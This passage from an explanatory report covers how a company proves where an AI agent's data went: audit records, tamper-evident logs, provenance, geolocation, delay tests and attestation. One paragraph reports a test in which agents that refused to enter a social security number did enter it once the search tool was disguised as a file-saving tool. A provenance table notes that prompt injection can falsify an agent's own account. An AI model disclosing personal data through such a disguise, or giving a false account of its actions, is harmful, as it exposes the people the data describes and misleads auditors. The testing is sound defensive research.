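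The company sets the following criteria before it starts. The limits for wrongful blocks, completed tasks and detection are business choices, and another company might reasonably choose different ones.

| Measure | Pass |
|---|---|
| Rule check | all 168 cases correct |
| Breaches per transfer and per session | none in the 3,500 forbidden cases or their twins |
| Wrongful blocks | no more than 10 of the 500 allowed transfers in any row |
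| Completed tasks | at least 90% of the number completed with the controls off |
| Time to detection | an alarm within five minutes for each of 20 planted breaches |
| Hostile team | no marked data at a forbidden receiver |

If the trials are independent, finding no breaches supports an upper bound of about 0.09% on the average breach rate across the seven rows, and about 0.6% on the rate for any single row. These bounds don't predict the rate in daily use, where most sessions are ordinary and full endpoints are rare.

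After a breach, the company finds and repairs the cause, then restarts the test with new cases. It also has to report the failed rounds, because a flawed system can pass by chance if it is tested enough times. A system with a true breach rate of 0.1% has a 3% chance of completing 3,500 trials without a breach. If the company repeated the test 20 times without improving the system, it would have a 46% chance of at least one round without a breach.

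## Proving where the data went

A clean test shows how the system handled invented records before launch. If the customer in Lyon later complains to a regulator, the company has to show what happened to record A on a particular afternoon, using records it made at the time. The regulator will want to know which data moved, where it came from, where it went, under which rule and who approved it. An auditor also needs evidence that no entry is missing from those records.

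### What one record should contain

Suppose the Frankfurt endpoint is full, and the agent program tries to send a context containing record A and drawing B to Virginia. The checker in front of the model endpoint blocks the call. An adequate record of the blocked call might look like this, with invented details.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number and time | 20417; 3 December 2026, 14:07:32 UTC |
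| Session and step | session 881, model call 30 |
| Actor | support agent, version 4.2, working for employee 112 |
| Data | whole context, including a name, address and service history from A, and one page of B |
| Sources | customer database, reference A-5521; drawing store, reference B-0310 |
| Label | Germany |
| Intended receiver | model provider's fallback endpoint |
| Place, and evidence for it | Virginia; provider's contract, last checked 1 December 2026 |
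| Purpose | repair advice for this customer |
| Rule | A may not leave Germany, France and Ireland with identifying details; version 7; from the customer contract |
| Approval | none; the rule allows no exception |
| Decision | blocked |
| Outcome | no connection to Virginia in the network log; call ran in Frankfurt 40 seconds later |
| Protection | checker's signature; hash of record 20416 |

The decision and the outcome need separate rows because a call that a checker decides to block can still go out by another route. The version number lets an auditor apply the rule as it stood on the day of the call.

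*Sovereign Assurance Boundary* proposes a similar record for actions that change a company's computing infrastructure. Before an action goes ahead, a signed certificate links the exact action, the policy version, the identity that may carry it out, a time limit and a hash of the evidence. A hash is a short code calculated from data, and it changes if the data changes. Approvers sign the action and the hash together, so nobody can reuse their approval for a different drawing. The design issues certificates only for actions it allows, so the Frankfurt company would have to add signed records of its refusals. The paper acknowledges that an authorised source may sign false evidence. If the company's register wrongly lists a tool as being in Ireland, the signed record will contain the same mistake.

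### Who could falsify the evidence

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 71 works related to execution provenance, a structured record of an agent's run that links data to the steps that used or produced it. The paper distinguishes between links logged directly by the software running the agent, links inferred afterwards by a person or model, and links declared by the agent, which are the weakest.

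The agent program in Frankfurt can log that record A was in the context when the model wrote an email to Detroit. Whether A influenced the email has to be inferred, for example by running the step again without A. The agent's statement that it used only drawing B is an unverified claim. For a model call, the log is enough to show that A was sent to the endpoint, because the endpoint receives the whole context whether or not the model uses it.

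| Evidence | Who could falsify it | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own account | the model, by mistake or after a prompt injection | whether the events it describes happened |
| Application trace | anyone who can edit the log or the agent program | transfers outside the traced program |
| Signed record from the checker | anyone with the signing key or control of the checker's inputs | transfers that bypassed the checker |
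| Network capture | whoever runs the capturing machine | encrypted contents, or where the receiver sent the data next |
| Provider's statement | the provider | other companies' handling of the data, or the provider's own mistakes |

None of the system descriptions that Wang and colleagues reviewed established that later changes to the traces could be detected. Whoever operates such an agent could edit, shorten or reorder its log. This matters little when operators read their own logs for debugging, but an auditor needs more protection. The forged messages in the home-automation experiment also showed that a log can be false from the start.

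A company can make later changes to its records detectable by including the hash of each record in the next one. Anyone who alters a record then has to recalculate every later hash. The operator could still do that, so the company should send the latest hash to an outside auditor each day.

A protected log can still omit a transfer that never reached the checker. The company can find such gaps by comparing records that different parties control. If the provider's usage log lists 41 model calls for a session and the checker's log lists 40, one call probably bypassed the check.

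### AudAgent's comparison with privacy policies

Someone also has to compare the records with the rules, but a busy agent produces too many records for people to read. *AudAgent* (Zheng, Chen and Hu, 2025) automates this comparison for privacy policies. Four language models read a supplier's policy and extract the kinds of data it covers and the conditions for collecting, using, disclosing and retaining each kind. The tool keeps the categories that at least three models found. While the agent runs, software on the user's device searches its traffic for personal data and checks each item against the policy and any rules the user has added. It can warn the user or block the message.

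In one test, a user forbade an agent to give personal email addresses to outside tools, then asked it to find more contact details for a friend, Bob. The agent included Bob's email address in a web search, and AudAgent flagged it. In another test, four agents, each built on a different company's model, refused to enter a US social security number into a web search. When the researchers disguised the search tool as one that saved files, the agents built on Claude and Gemini entered the number. AudAgent can block such a call with a built-in rule against disclosing these numbers.

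AudAgent added 0.12 to 0.51 seconds per task. It found 75% of the personal details in one set of 100 prompts and 52% in a harder set of 100 samples. Its F1 scores, which count both missed details and false alarms against a perfect score of 1, were 0.80 and 0.57. An audit trail that relied on this detector would omit nearly half the details in text like the second set, a problem that labels attached at the source avoid.

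AudAgent's policy model includes recipients and retention periods but not location, so a disclosure to an approved model provider would pass whether the call went to Frankfurt or Virginia. The Frankfurt company could add a location field, but it would still need reliable evidence of where the server is.

### Looking up a server's address

The easiest check is to look up the server's IP address, its numerical address on the internet, in a database that maps addresses to places. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Leung and Gasser (2026) tested four vendors' databases on public test servers run by network and hosting companies. IPinfo's database gave the right country for 95.7% of about 2,750 addresses of the older type, IPv4, while the other three were right for between 56% and 65%. For the newer type, IPv6, IPinfo's was right for 68.8%.

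Both researchers work for IPinfo, and they used its delay measurements to decide which servers' published locations to trust, so the comparison may favour its database. Published locations are unreliable too. Nine of the 18 server providers had at least one server that replied too quickly to be in its stated location. A directory listed one server in London, while the hosting company's own page listed it in Sydney.

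Some of the confusion starts with network operators, which publish files called geofeeds stating where their IP addresses are. *Geoflaw* (Gasser, 2026) found about 3,800 blocks of addresses that different geofeeds place in different locations. In 26% of these conflicts, no file was authoritative.

Address lookups are also weak evidence of where a person views data on a phone. *Lost in the Prefix* (Nabi, Bliton and colleagues, 2026) reports median errors of 179 to 207 km on mobile networks, compared with 3 to 16 km on fixed ones. An error of that size could make an employee in Lyon appear to be in Switzerland. A lookup can therefore be a reason to investigate a possible transfer, but it shouldn't be used alone to decide whether one occurred.

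### Measuring delay

Delay gives firmer evidence because a signal can't travel faster than light. In optical fibre, light covers about 200 km per millisecond. If a landmark, a computer at a known position, gets a reply after t milliseconds, the machine that replied is within

r = ½ × 200t = 100t km.

A host that replies to a landmark in Frankfurt within 1 millisecond must be within 100 km of it, and therefore in Germany. A reply within 5 milliseconds rules out Virginia but not Paris or Zurich. A slow reply proves little, because the signal may have taken a detour or the host may have added a delay.

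In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) used this method on rented AI processors. With 168 landmarks, they placed one machine within 44 km of its claimed data centre and ruled out all 11 false locations they tried. Another machine had fewer landmarks nearby, and they could place it only within 270 km.

Landmarks' reported locations can also be wrong. Alpay and Alpay discarded a 169th landmark because its reply time was physically impossible. *Rooting Out Incorrect RIPE Atlas Probe Geolocations* (2024) found that 2.4% of the probes in the same public network apparently had the wrong reported location at some point.

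A dishonest host could also have a nearby machine answer for a distant one. To counter this, Alpay and Alpay identify the processor by small differences in how quickly its parts reach memory. But their network test timed responses from an open port on the host computer, not from the processor itself, so using the two checks together makes this deception harder but doesn't rule it out.

Outside auditors can use network delay to check where servers are without a supplier's help. Gamero-Garrido, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Empirically Measuring Data Localization in the EU*, loaded popular websites from 19 EU countries in 2022. They looked up the locations of the servers that answered and confirmed some of the foreign ones with delay tests. On average, 2.3% of the servers were in countries without an adequacy decision, a group that then included the United States. This method can't track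 where a server sends the data next.

A hosted model has the same problem. The customer can time only the address that answers, which may be a gateway in Frankfurt that forwards requests to a model in Virginia. The total response time doesn't help much either, because the detour to Virginia, about 6,500 km away, can add as little as 65 milliseconds to an answer that takes several seconds. *GeoFINDR* (2025) is designed to work even when providers lie about location, but customers have to run its test on the rented machine, which they can't do with a hosted model.

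### Hardware attestation and what providers offer

In hardware attestation, a processor uses a built-in key to sign a statement about itself. Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues point out in *Proof of Cloud* (2025) that standard attestation shows which code is running but not where. Researchers with physical access to machines have extracted such keys for under $1,000, so a valid signature doesn't prove that the machine is in a guarded data centre.

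Their remedy adds a signature from a second security chip, certified by the cloud provider, and checks that both signatures describe the same machine. They built a prototype on Google Cloud. The method can show that software runs on the provider's hardware, so it would expose a reseller who secretly ran the model elsewhere. But it relies on the provider to certify its sites honestly, so it would not expose a cloud company that misreported its own data centres.

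*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) combines attestation with delay measurements. An AI chip would sign its reply to a nearby landmark, so another machine couldn't answer for it. The combination would give stronger evidence than either method alone, but chip manufacturers would first have to release the software. The paper puts the cost at under $1 million for the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks.

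Two major suppliers of hosted models offer a simpler option, a field that shows where inference ran. A sample log entry in AWS's *Unlocking AI flexibility in Switzerland* shows a request made in Zurich and processed in Spain. If that request had contained record A, the entry would have revealed a breach. On a newer AWS endpoint, however, AWS says customers have to turn on logging for inference calls and pay extra for it.

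Anthropic's *Data residency* describes a similar field in each response, but the field's value for worldwide routing is "global", so the Frankfurt company couldn't tell from it whether a call had stayed in Germany. Anthropic also warns that its US-only setting for business customers doesn't cover data storage or connected services such as Slack.

The provider fills in these fields, so they can't reveal when it is wrong about its own servers, as TikTok was. They can still show an ordinary fallback to another location. The Frankfurt company should save the field with every call and raise an alarm when the value is missing or is a forbidden location.

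### Logs that contain the data

The simplest way to prove what an agent sent is to keep a copy, but the log must then stay within the same limits as the data. The Frankfurt company's trace store in Dublin broke the limits on drawing B because it held such a copy. An audit can also cause a transfer, for example if an audit firm in Chicago opens the log remotely.

AWS reduces the storage problem by keeping its logs in the region where the request began, even if the model ran elsewhere. It records details such as the time and region by default, but saves the full prompt and answer only if the customer turns on that setting.

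Under the GDPR, a company must be able to show that it complies, but it must also hold no more personal data than it needs. Wang and colleagues write that these requirements can conflict, because removing sensitive material from a trace can remove what an auditor would check. They suggest that it may be enough to protect the structure of a run, meaning its steps, links and order. An auditor could then detect a missing step without reading the customer's complaint.

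Similarly, the record of the blocked call contains reference numbers and types of data instead of the customer's details. If an auditor needs to know whether an email to Detroit contained a name, the company can show them the full text in Germany. It should keep such texts separately, under their original labels, and delete them after a fixed period.

Anyone who has the plain hash of a phone number can recover the number by hashing every possible number until one matches. Adding a secret key to the calculation stops people without the key from doing this, but the company should still treat the hash as personal data, like any other pseudonym.

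Record C is harder to log because the Frankfurt company must delete its German copy within 24 hours, and removing an entry breaks a chain of hashes. It is safest to log only a reference that the Indian payment company can look up. If the Frankfurt company needs the contents for a few hours, it can encrypt them with a key it uses for nothing else and put only the hash of the encrypted text in the chain. It can then delete the encrypted text and the key on time while leaving the chain intact. A lawyer should confirm that the remaining entry doesn't count as payment data.
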